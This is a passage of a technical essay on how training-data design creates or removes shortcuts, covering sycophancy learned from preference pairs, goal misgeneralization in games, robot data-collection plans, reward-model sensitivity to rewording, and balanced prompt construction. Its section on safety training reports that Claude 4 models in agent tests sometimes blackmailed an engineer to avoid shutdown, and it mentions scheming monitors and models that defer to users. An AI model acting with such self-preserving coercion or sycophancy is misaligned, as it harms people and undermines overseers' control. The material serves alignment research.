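The trained model therefore moves towards everything that $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not that behavior improves the responses. In half of OLMo 3's main data, $C$ was Qwen3-32B and $R$ was Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gave in to users far more often.

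Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on the same prompts, with responses written by different pairs of models drawn from nine models in three families. The trained models gave in at different rates, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' own rates explained 76% of that variation. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses had effects at least as large as DPO's. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase, which makes sense because it doesn't train the model away from rejected responses.

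The signal is also spread thinly over the data. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so deleting a random 70% of the dataset would not have removed the habit. The formula strictly covers only responses to prompts like those in training. The data contain very few arguments with users, and it is unclear why the habit extends to them. The trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently, and the test used only multiple-choice questions.

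In this data, the model that wrote a response completely determines whether the response wins, so their effects can't be separated. Choosing the writers at random before a judge picks the winner weakens this link but doesn't remove it, because capable models win more often. In these families, capable models also tended to give in more often, which is how Blank and colleagues explain the smaller increase from the pool of 23 models. They recommend choosing preferred and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy. That works for sycophancy, but it can't control for habits that nobody has measured.

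Having each model write the preferred response as often as the rejected one also controls for unmeasured habits, as long as they depend on which model wrote the text. The simplest way to do this is to sample both responses from the same model and let a judge choose between them, although the judge's own biases remain. With several models, the developer can keep equal numbers of wins in each direction for every pair of models, but this means discarding many comparisons in which the stronger model won.

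A model that edits responses can leave its own habits in the text, and those habits can predict reward unless its text wins and loses equally often. RRM's added pairs avoid this problem because every borrowed text wins and loses equally often before filtering. Crome comes close, since Gemini writes both the upgraded responses that win and the downgraded ones that lose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o writes only losing responses, and nobody has checked which of GPT-4o's other habits the corrected reward models learned to penalize.

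## Trials of more varied tasks and environments

Editing responses takes planning, so many developers instead collect a wide variety of tasks and hope that no shortcut works on all of them. Whether this helps depends on what varies. Suppose the developer of the claim-checking model replaces her 1,000 prompts with 100,000 on subjects from rivers to tax law, but confident users are still right 90% of the time. The larger set may make the model better at judging claims, but following confidence still earns an average reward of 0.90 per prompt.

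### Games in which the coin moves

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well trained agents generalize. The character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates as many levels as researchers want. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, found that agents trained on enough levels learned to play nearly perfectly on all of them. With too few levels, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves. CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a suite of games whose levels are also generated by programs.

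Despite all this variety, the coin was always at the end of the level. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* moved the coin, agents generally ran past it to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which had learned how to play but not to look for the coin. It collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

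Varying the coin's position had a much larger effect, even in small amounts. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and higher shares helped more. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, agents also found coins everywhere else. Training therefore didn't have to include every position, as long as it included levels where an agent could run to the end without collecting the coin.

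A maze game required more variation. The agent was a mouse trained to find cheese placed somewhere in a region at the upper right corner. As the researchers enlarged this region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Presumably, heading for the corner remains a good strategy as long as the cheese is never far from it.

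### Practising where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured what share of conflict levels agents need in three maze games. With random sampling, they needed about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. A small share can fail because a policy that always follows the shortcut then loses little reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of levels are conflict levels, that policy loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training that only gets within $\alpha$ of the best possible score can end with it.

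The proposed remedy is to train on levels with high regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. In the claims example, a policy that follows confidence has a regret of 1 on each of the 100 conflict prompts and 0 on the other 900. Selecting prompts by regret would pick out the conflict prompts even if no one had identified the shortcut.

In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were conflict levels. The strongest method also edited levels to make similar ones and used a program to calculate the best possible score. It succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of conflict levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

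The best possible score usually can't be calculated, so practical versions use the highest score the agent has achieved on a level. In the most complex game, this estimate made the editing method do worse than random sampling. A language model could have a similar problem with claims it can't judge. One lucky guess would set the best score at 1 while the average stayed near 0.5, so training would keep repeating a question from which the model learns nothing. Selecting levels by regret also requires conflict levels to choose from. When the starting set had none, the method worked only if its edits could create them.

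### Data-collection plans for robots

Robot researchers have come closest to testing experimental designs, because each new combination of conditions in a scene takes effort to set up. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared several plans for choosing the combinations. The grid below shows three of them for four objects and four table heights. D marks the combinations in the diagonal plan, L those in the L plan and S those in the stair plan.

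| | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | D, L, S | L | L | L |
| Object 2 | L, S | D, S | | |
| Object 3 | L | S | D, S | |
| Object 4 | L | | S | D, S |

The diagonal plan changes both factors together, so each object appears at only one height. The L plan starts from a base scene and changes one factor at a time, always returning to the base. The stair plan also changes one factor at a time, but continues from the current scene instead of returning to the base. A single-factor plan covers only the first row or column of the grid, and a random plan picks cells anywhere in it.

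The simulated robot had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. The researchers varied five factors, with ten values for each: the object's texture and position, the table's texture, the camera's position and the other objects in view. They compared plans with equal numbers of demonstrations and scene changes. For pairs of factors, the diagonal, L and stair plans generally did better than the random one, and after 20 changes they did almost as well as covering all 100 combinations. Single-factor plans did poorly for most pairs.

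When all five factors varied, only the stair plan did much better than random. It was also the only plan that clearly improved when the researchers doubled the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000. It covers more diverse combinations than the L plan, which never changes more than one factor from the base scene. Fisher and Yates made a similar argument against experiments that vary one factor at a time.

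Gao and colleagues then trained a real robot to put a fork into a container. They varied five factors with four values each, which takes 16 scenes under either the L or the stair plan, and collected ten demonstrations in each scene. They also trained the robot's policies on BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot demonstrations. In two new kitchens, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 trials with the stair plan and 24 of 40 with the L plan. It succeeded once when trained on the same number of demonstrations from a single scene. Without BridgeData V2, success fell to 0 of 40 for the stair plan and 11 of 40 for the L plan. These trials show that varying the scene helps, but the team didn't try a random plan on the real robot, so they don't show that planning the variation helps.

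### Why the diagonal plan worked

By the standards of experimental design, the diagonal plan is as bad as possible because its two factors are completely aliased, like truth and confidence in the 900 matching prompts. It could still work because most of the factors were nuisances. The robot should reach for the object in the same way whatever the textures of the object and the table. If the two textures always vary together, nobody can tell which of them a policy responds to. But the policy should respond to neither, so training only needs to cover enough values of each.

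Object position differs from the other factors because it determines where the arm should go. When position and table texture vary together along a diagonal, each texture appears with only one position, so texture predicts the right movement perfectly. Four of the ten factor pairs in the simulation included position, and an average over all ten can't show whether policies used this shortcut.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, deliberately used diagonals in which both factors matter. They fine-tuned six pretrained robot policies on instructions such as "grasp the red cube" and "grasp the yellow sphere", with each colour always paired with one shape. Then they gave an impossible instruction, such as to grasp a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of trials in which the policy followed the first and the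 second factor, the dominance of the first is

$$\frac{N_1-N_2}{N_1+N_2}.$$

Between colour and object type, the policies followed colour in 59% to 79% of the trials where they followed either, a lead of 17.5 to 57.3 percentage points. All six policies also followed colour more often than size or location. Size and the type of action ("push" or "lift") were usually the weakest factors. Text features had a similar ranking, with language strong and lying weak. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the videos and agreed with human labels about 89% of the time.

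Qi and colleagues used the ranking to design a new plan. It combines the stair plan, which covers the diagonal and the cells next to it, with a full column in which the stronger factor varies while the weaker one stays fixed. They tested it on a real robot in three tasks, each with a four-by-four grid, and ran 48 trials per result.

| Plan | Buns, 100 demonstrations | Buns, 200 | Pizza, 100 | Cups, 100 |
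|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 22.9% | 37.5% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Random | 37.5% | 47.9% | 50.0% | 47.9% |
| New plan | 54.2% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The comparison leaves out the stair plan, so the extra column may have contributed little. The L plan's poor result makes sense because every instruction in it contains the base colour or the base location, and a policy can succeed in training by following whichever of the two isn't the base value. That rule doesn't determine what to do when both differ from the base. The L plan did better in Gao and colleagues' simulations, where most factors were nuisances.

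### Datasets made of separate parts

Large datasets often combine smaller ones that different teams collected independently. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, contains more than a million recordings, but each team tended to use only a few tasks, scenes and camera positions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller datasets. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from another. The policies had apparently learned to recognise the smaller dataset from how the scene looked and to ignore the instruction.

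Xing and colleagues measure the problem for two parts of equal size that have no task and no viewpoint in common. The viewpoint then reveals which part a recording belongs to, which is one bit of information about the task. Dividing by the average information in the two factors gives

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies (in bits) of tasks and viewpoints within each part. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each part, $C=8$ and $\bar I$ is a third. The viewpoint still reveals the part with certainty, but it only narrows the task down to four, so the policy has to read the instruction as well.

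In simulation, three kinds of policy relied less on the viewpoint when each part of the dataset was more varied or the two parts were more alike. But in one test, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint reduced one policy's success on new combinations to zero.

In an experiment with a real robot, the researchers started with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and then tried two remedies. The shortcut score in the table measures how often the robot did the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

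| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked even though the first two still appeared from only one viewpoint each. Statisticians would call the enlarged design connected, because a chain of shared values links all its parts. It can separate the effects of object and viewpoint if the two don't interact. A developer who has inherited prompts from several teams could try something similar by having every team write some prompts for one shared task. That would take less work than having each team write every kind of prompt, but it depends on the model applying what it learns from the shared task to the others.

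### How many combinations are enough

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an orthogonal array directly in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. A simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. The researchers trained it on 16 of them, chosen so that every pair of values appeared exactly once. It succeeded on 78.2% of the tasks it hadn't seen. A policy trained on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded on 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, probably because each task got more demonstrations.

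This array has strength two, so it contains the kind of shortcut that ruined the eight-run array of claims. In the 16 training tasks, the object and the container together determine the button, so the robot could have learned to ignore the button instruction. Its success on new tasks shows that it mostly followed the instruction. A direct instruction to press a button is much easier to follow than a rule that combines two other instructions. This result is only mildly reassuring for a developer whose intended feature is truth, because a rule that combines tone and claimed expertise may be easier to learn than checking a claim.

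The diagonal plan failed here, with the robot succeeding on only 0.4% of new combinations after training on four tasks that covered every object, container and button once. Each part of the instruction determined a different part of the action, so the factors were rival predictors. But the robot had learned the individual skills, and adding one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success on new combinations to 54.7%.

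It is less clear how much the exact balance of the array mattered. Success on unseen tasks also levelled off at around 16 training tasks when Wang and colleagues picked the tasks at random, provided every value appeared at least once. With fewer tasks, the robot did better on a new one if more of its pairs of values had appeared in training. The array had a clearer advantage over random sets when the researchers had only 16 or 32 demonstrations for correcting a policy with poor coverage.

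In a harder version, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The robot therefore had to take that container into account when placing the first object. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but cut the number of pairings of first object and second container from 12 to four, and the robot more often put the first object into the container reserved for the second. When the right action depends on two factors together, the training data needs to cover combinations of them, not just each factor separately.

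Studies of images have also found that the range of combinations in the training data matters more than the amount of data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on part of a grid of combinations. Adding new combinations improved results on those still left out more than adding images of combinations already covered.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that very few combinations can be enough under the strong assumption that a pretrained model represents every combination as a sum of two parts, one for each concept. For two concepts with $n$ values each, a simple classifier then needs only two combinations per value, or $2n$ out of $n^2$, to classify all the rest correctly. With ten values each, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The stair plan covers 19, so its success in the robot simulations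 is less surprising. The assumption fails if the concepts interact. On Gao and colleagues' real robot, the L plan succeeded on only two of nine new combinations of object position and table height, both of which affect how the arm has to grasp.

### More varied instructions for language models

Researchers working on language models have mostly studied variety in the instructions. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) trained small GPT-2 models to rewrite strings of characters according to a rule given in the prompt. Every training set had a million examples, but the number of rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they had seen, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The ability to apply new rules rose sharply at around 400 training rules.

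*Only-IF* (2024) added examples in which the rule doesn't apply and the model should leave the text alone. Models generalized well after training on about 400 rules, even when these examples made up most of the data and copying the input was usually right. With more rules, the share of such examples made little difference. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports a similar benefit for writing code, where adding instructions unrelated to code improved performance.

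These experiments vary the intended feature, which is the instruction the model should follow. A model can memorise a few rules, but with many it has to learn what they have in common. That is a good reason to use many different claims in the developer's prompt set. But none of these experiments included a shortcut that predicted the right answer across all the rules, as tone does across all the claims. Adding more rules would not have made such a shortcut any less useful to the model.

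Research on the composition of preference data has a similar gap. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, separately varied how a language model scores responses, which prompts a dataset contains and which responses it pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version. The best results came from simple scores given to each response individually, prompts on which different models' responses got similar scores, and pairs of good responses with a moderate difference in quality. Adding the three improvements in turn raised the average benchmark score by 1.78, 1.07 and 2.46 points, or 5.31 in total.

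He and colleagues take this sum as confirmation that each component contributes independently. But the gains from successive steps always add up to the total, whether or not the components interact. To test for interactions, they would have had to train models on all eight combinations, as in Yates's trial on peas. Their benchmarks also measured general ability, not reliance on shortcuts. Several use language models as judges, and any bias in the judges toward long or heavily formatted answers could raise those scores.

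### Safety training beyond chat

Variety in training began to matter in practice for AI companies when their models started using tools and carrying out tasks on their own. In one set of tests, a model working as an agent in a fictional company learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from stories about misbehaving AI.

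To test the effect of more varied prompts, researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to chat prompts that contained harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were no use for answering them. Training on a mixture that included these prompts reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests slightly but significantly faster than training on the plain ones.

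The unused tools may have affected the result. If tools appear in training only when the model earns reward for completing a task, and never when it should refuse, their presence predicts which behaviour earns reward. Adding unused tools to harmful requests supplies the missing examples, where tools are present and the model should refuse. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe it this way, and the background instructions changed too, so this is only a possibility. A developer could test it by varying whether tools are present independently of whether the request is harmful, and changing nothing else.

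Their other experiments suggest that the quality of the responses matters more than how closely the prompts resemble the test. The starting model misbehaved in 22% of trials. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations lowered this only to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which *users* face a dilemma and ask for advice, lowered it to about 1%. Without the step in which Claude rewrote these responses to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Since that step didn't change the prompts, their variety can't explain most of the improvement.

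Training on chat data can improve behaviour in agent tasks. In *SIGMA* (2026), training only on single exchanges about dilemmas cut the average rate of misbehaviour in agent tests from 79.1% to 3.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 9.0% with reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that the effects of training on simple conversations carried over to agent tasks after the model had first trained on documents about its intended values. But documents alone may not be enough. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect of the documents faded as the tests moved further from the training data, and on agent tasks the models were indistinguishable from one that had received no such training.

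The broadest laboratory test so far comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations by combining 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. This resembles a factorial design, in which each trait occurs with many kinds of content. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with these conversations. The resulting model beat one trained for equally long on only ordinary data in 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

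The variety of domains may not have caused the gains. When the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. In both experiments, the comparison model had no training on the traits, so the gains could come from rewarding good behaviour in any domain. A test of variety would compare models trained on equal amounts of trait data from one domain and from twelve.

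Two other papers give reasons for caution. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained models to detect misbehaviour in conversations. Adding more kinds of misbehaviour to the training data reliably improved detection of scheming, but it had little effect on detection of other kinds or made it worse. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that how to act safely can depend on the task in a more complicated way than how to complete it does. An agent may therefore need more examples to learn to complete new tasks safely than to learn to complete them at all. In such cases, even a dataset without shortcuts might contain too few tasks.

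## Turning a design into text and checking it

A minus sign in the confidence column of a design table means that the user is hesitant. Someone then has to write a message that readers take as hesitant, and that message may also be longer or politer than the confident version. The model learns from the text, which may be unbalanced even when the levels that the developer assigned are balanced.

### The same problem in social science

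Social scientists who run experiments with texts call such a feature a latent treatment. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of a study in which people read descriptions of a political candidate and the researcher wants to know the effect of mentioning military service. She can randomly assign whole descriptions, but not the mention of military service on its own. Fong and Grimmer (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that randomly assigning texts is therefore not enough, because an unmeasured feature may accompany the one of interest. Their method needs further assumptions, which *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists. The 900 matching prompts violate one of these, that no two latent treatments are perfectly collinear.

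Conjoint experiments avoid part of the problem by building each description from separate attributes, such as age and profession, and setting each attribute at random. Researchers then usually report the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over all settings of the others, much like a main effect in a factorial design. This works well when each attribute is a line in a list, but less well in running prose, where tone affects every sentence.

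Changing only one phrase in a text can still alter what readers believe about other things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Adding background details to the description reduces the imbalance in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but leaves other beliefs unbalanced. Dafoe and colleagues also tried writing a natural experiment into the story, so that something like chance explains the attribute. This can reduce imbalance in all background beliefs, but it introduces new complications.

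A model might likewise infer that a hesitant user is younger or less educated. This matters little for training on the crossed prompt set, but it matters more for measurement, because a change in the model's answers might be a response to the user's apparent age rather than to the hesitancy.

In *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*, Li and Gulotty recommend measuring whether people who have read the text took in the information and whether it changed the intended belief. The equivalent for a prompt set is to have a reader label the finished prompts.

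Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, do something similar for generated text by strengthening one internal feature of a language model during generation. They can set the strength exactly, but how strongly the feature appears in the text varies with the context, the feature and the model, so they measure it afterwards. They call such steering "rarely surgical" because it also disturbs related features.

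Correcting for those disturbances afterwards is hard. The obvious method is to compare texts whose numerical representations are similar except for the treatment, but as Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) point out in *The Confounder Trap*, a representation detailed enough to capture the side effects usually reveals the treatment as well. They prove that if the best possible classifier misjudges the treatment with probability $R_b$, then at most a share $R_b/\alpha$ of texts have a predicted probability of treatment between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With an error rate of 1%, for instance, at most 10% of texts have a predicted probability between 10% and 90%, and the rest have hardly any counterparts to compare them with. They suggest hiding the words that define the treatment before computing the representation. If a developer can still change her prompts, it is easier to fix the text.

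### Rewriting twice

When a language model edits a text to change one feature, it tends to correct other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how this distorts estimates of what a reward model rewards. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, and when they asked GPT-4o to change how each review began and nothing else, it also fixed the typos.

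One such review scored −7.6 and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that beginning with a vowel costs two points. The correction is to rewrite the rewrite, so that the review begins with a vowel again. This third text had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. For a text $y$ that has the feature, the estimate is

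$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite that sets the feature to $w$. Both texts in the comparison have been through GPT-4o, so its habits cancel. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites drifted away from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

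On leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than a plain comparison of responses with and without each feature. One reward model, built partly to reduce length bias, had improved less on length than the plain comparison suggested, and may have started to penalise complexity. This is a reason to distrust audits that only correlate features with scores.

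The proof that the method works requires that unintended changes be equally likely in both directions of editing and that their effect on the reward not depend on the feature. Edits to confidence may well violate the first assumption. Making a message hesitant usually adds words ("I could be wrong, but") and making it confident removes them, so the changes in length do not cancel out. The developer would have to tell the rewriter to keep the length fixed, then check the word counts. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite remains subjective.

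Training data need the same precaution. If every hesitant prompt were an edited version of a confident original, signs of editing would correlate with hesitation.

### Rewording can change the reward

A reward model's scores can change even when a rewrite changes nothing that matters. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase the prompts and responses of RewardBench. On the paraphrases, a standard reward model's accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points on chat, 6.6 on difficult chat, 11.8 on safety and 4.9 on reasoning. Training the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores cut the loss to 1.4 points on chat and 3.9 on safety, but hardly helped on difficult chat or reasoning. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

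Wu and colleagues found a perfectly aliased shortcut in the benchmark's mathematics pairs, where every preferred solution puts the final answer in a box and every rejected one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for worst-case paraphrases. GPT-4o reworded the words that most affected the score for up to 15 rounds, stopping once the reward model's preference flipped. This reversed 31% to 53% of correct preferences on HH-RLHF, depending on the model, and 28% to 64% on a test of truthfulness. These rates show how often a harmful paraphrase exists, and ordinary rewording does much less damage. Some of the paraphrases also seem to change more than the wording. In one example, "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your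 go-to", which a reader could reasonably rate lower for tone.

Models that judge videos of robots can also be sensitive to wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), rewording an instruction to describe the goal instead of the action made some general-purpose models switch between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically as reward models were much more consistent. Some models that were accurate on average still changed their verdicts.

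Using a model to grade responses can undo the balance of a prompt set. In the claims example, the developer knows which claims are true, but she may need a model to classify whether a free-form response confirms or corrects the claim. If the model labels a cautious "that's broadly right" as a confirmation when the user is confident and as a correction when the user is hesitant, the reward depends on tone again. She can check for this by grading the same response under both wordings of the prompt and counting how often the reward changes.

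### When only a few features fit in a prompt

A short message cannot contain a greeting, a deadline, a job title, a quotation and an anecdote all at once. Dropping the impossible combinations from an orthogonal array unbalances it, so statisticians have worked on designs with the limit built in from the start. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) consider designs in which each run includes exactly $k$ of $p$ components.

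With $n$ runs, each component should appear $\bar r=nk/p$ times and each pair of components should appear together $\bar\lambda=nk(k-1)/(p(p-1))$ times. If these aren't whole numbers, the counts can only come close. The method therefore minimises

$$\Phi=\frac{w_1}{p}\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2+\frac{w_2}{\binom p2}\sum_{i<j}(\lambda_{ij}-\bar\lambda)^2,$$

where $r_j$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ are the actual counts and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The algorithm starts with random runs and goes through them one at a time. In each run it swaps an included component for an excluded one if that lowers $\Phi$, and it stops when a full pass brings no improvement. It then repeats the search from other starting points and keeps the best design.

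Xie and colleagues tested this on instructions that people add to mathematics prompts, such as "Think through this step by step". With 15 instructions and three per prompt, there were 455 possible prompts, of which they could test only 21. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 school-level problems with each prompt, and a regression estimated how much each instruction helped. To set the weights, they ran a small pilot with one instruction at a time, then used simulations to find which weights would best identify the instructions that mattered.

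A nearly ideal design for 15 instructions and 21 prompts of three has existed since the nineteenth century. Kirkman's schoolgirl problem is to arrange 15 girls in rows of three on each of seven days so that no two share a row twice. If each girl is an instruction and each row is a prompt, four days' rows plus one row from a fifth day make 21 prompts in which each instruction appears four or five times and no pair appears more than once. It is hard to tell how close the computer search came to this, because the paper reports zero imbalance for its tuned designs, but 63 appearances cannot be divided equally among 15 instructions.

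The results on new problems were mixed. For each of nine designs, Xie and colleagues built one prompt from the three instructions that looked best and another from the three that looked worst. Eight of the nine correctly identified a harmful prompt, which lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points from a baseline of about 83%. Finding helpful instructions was harder:

| Design | Change in accuracy with the "best" three (points, ± standard error) |
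|---|---|
| Tuned for five active instructions | +1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Tuned for four active instructions | +1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Random | +1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Untuned, equal weights | −0.4 |

None of these gains is clearly above zero. Xie and colleagues attribute the random design's success to luck, because its regression gave little reason to trust the ranking. They may be right, but they tried only one design of each kind, so the tuned designs' results could also be due to luck.

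TCARD suits the choice of wordings for a training set, but truth shouldn't be one of the 15 components, because a design with a fixed number of components can't make them fully independent of each other. Instead, the developer should write each chosen wording twice, once with a true claim and once with a false one.

### Building the set of claims

To build her 1,000 prompts, the developer picks five features besides truth and confidence that could easily correlate with them: length, politeness, formality, claimed expertise and the position of the claim. With two values each, these features have 32 combinations. She drops any that nobody could write naturally and sets aside four others for testing.

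She then collects 300 topics, keeps 50 for testing, and writes a true and a false claim about each. The false claims reuse the endings of true ones, as with the rivers and seas, so that a name alone doesn't reveal whether a claim is true. Each claim goes into a confident message and a hesitant one, which makes four prompts per topic and 250 in each cell of the training set. The other five features vary at random between topics but stay the same across each topic's four prompts.

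The safest way to write the messages is to have a model write each one with a gap for the claim, then fill the gap with the true claim in one copy and the false claim in the other. Because the model writes the message without seeing the claim, its wording can't depend on whether the claim is true. The confident and hesitant messages should both be rewrites, for the reason RATE illustrates.

Even identical wording can read differently around different claims. "I could be wrong, but isn't Paris in France?" sounds like sarcasm. A second model should therefore label each feature of the finished prompts without knowing which level the developer assigned. Recent studies offer some models for this step:

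- In *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a habit in Mandarin text, researchers scored edited responses without labels showing which version was which. They compared versions only if these had equal scores on every other applicable quality. Repeated scores matched exactly 78.5% of the time and came within one point 96.2% of the time.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked each paraphrased prompt with four separate judgements: whether it kept the meaning, whether it kept the constraints of the task, whether it was natural English and whether the wording had really changed. The researchers also read 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. (Finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)
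- *RMGAP* (2026) had a model write prompts meant to favour one particular response, then scored how strongly each prompt did so. This checks the intended feature instead of the shortcuts.

The wording of the labelling prompt can also affect the labels. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement between judgements made with differently worded instructions, although people had rated the instructions as largely equivalent. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared this kind of disagreement with the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same judge. On preference questions, rewording clearly reduced agreement more than repetition did for some judges, and made no detectable difference for others. The developer should therefore run each labelling prompt twice and also try a second wording, or she may mistake ordinary noise for a fault in her data.

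She should also blank out the claim when she asks about tone. A labeller who recognises a false claim might rate its author as less sure, which would create a correlation in the labels that isn't in the prompts. She can then use a smaller sample with the claims visible to catch cases like the sarcastic one.

### What a small writing error does

Suppose the developer skips the gaps and has a model write each complete prompt from a description. Asked for a hesitant user with a true claim, the model sometimes states the fact flatly. As a result, 10% of the 500 "hesitant" prompts read as confident, and all 50 of them contain true claims. (The 10% is an assumption, chosen for the arithmetic.) The labels then show this:

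| | Reads as confident | Reads as hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 300 | 200 |
| Claim false | 250 | 250 |

The correlation between truth and confidence is

$$\frac{300\cdot250-250\cdot200}{\sqrt{550\cdot450\cdot500\cdot500}}\approx0.10.$$

If a share $e$ of hesitant prompts fails in this way, the correlation is $e/\sqrt{1-e^2}$, which is almost equal to the error rate. If the same 50 errors fell evenly on true and false claims, the correlation would be zero.

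A single correlation of 0.10 does limited harm. A policy that follows tone is right on 550 prompts out of 1,000, so a model that can judge 80% of claims would be right less often if it let tone override its knowledge. Several correlations of this size can do more harm together. If 25 unrelated features each pointed to the right answer 55% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 69% of the time.

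The developer needs tone labels for the whole set, because a quick read would probably miss the pattern. Among 50 randomly chosen prompts, she would expect two or three that sound too confident, and she probably wouldn't notice that they all contain true claims. A labelled sample of 100 is also too small, since chance alone gives correlations of about ±0.10 at that size. If the labeller gets tone right 90% of the time for both true and false claims, the measured correlation will be about 0.08, so she should treat small values as underestimates.

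The table of correlations covers only the features on her list. To look for others, she can blank out the claim in each prompt, train a classifier to predict from the remaining text whether the claim is true, and test it on new topics. Accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the remaining text helps predict the answer. Accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better classifier might still find a pattern.

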